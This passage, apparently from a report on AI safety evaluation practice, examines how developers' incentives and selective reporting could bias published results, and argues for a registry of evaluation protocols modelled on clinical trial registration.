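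Each party would have something to lose. Developers would share the cost of finding better methods, but a published comparison might reveal working attacks or show that the official method misses half of the failures. Government institutes would get results they could compare across companies, but if they depend on voluntary access, they may hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses a company. An outside evaluator could prove that its methods work, but competitors might then copy them, or a cheaper method might turn out to work just as well. A registry could reduce some of these risks by publishing a protocol's date and general subject immediately and keeping the protocol itself sealed until the model's release.

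### How selective reporting would distort the record

The same incentives could decide which results are published. Suppose definitions of harm have no effect and 20 developers each test them with 60 testers. By chance, about ten will find a lower success rate with the definition. If only those ten publish, the pooled estimate will be a drop of about 2.3 points, with an interval from roughly 0.5 to 4.1. With 40 developers and 20 publications, the interval would be narrower but would still exclude the true effect of zero.

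In alignment evaluation, the distortion would probably favour lenient judges, because companies have reason to prefer methods that flag fewer failures. Comparisons in which a lenient judge does better are therefore more likely to be published, and readers of the published studies could conclude that lenient judges are more accurate.

Results can also be lost without any bad intent. Treweek and colleagues know of SWATs that were never published. Arundel and colleagues warn that reporting a SWAT in the host trial's main paper can delay its results for years and make them harder to find for people searching for SWATs. An embedded experiment reported in an appendix to a company's safety report would be similarly hard to find.

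A registry lets readers count the missing results. *Exploring trial publication and research waste in COVID-19 randomised trials* checked 357 registered trials of three treatments and found public results for only 107. Registration didn't make the other 250 teams publish, and it can't show what they found. But a reader who knows that 70% of the results are missing will trust a pooled estimate less, and can ask the researchers for the rest. An evaluation registry could go further and require the raw counts for each group within six months of the model's release, even if nobody writes a paper.
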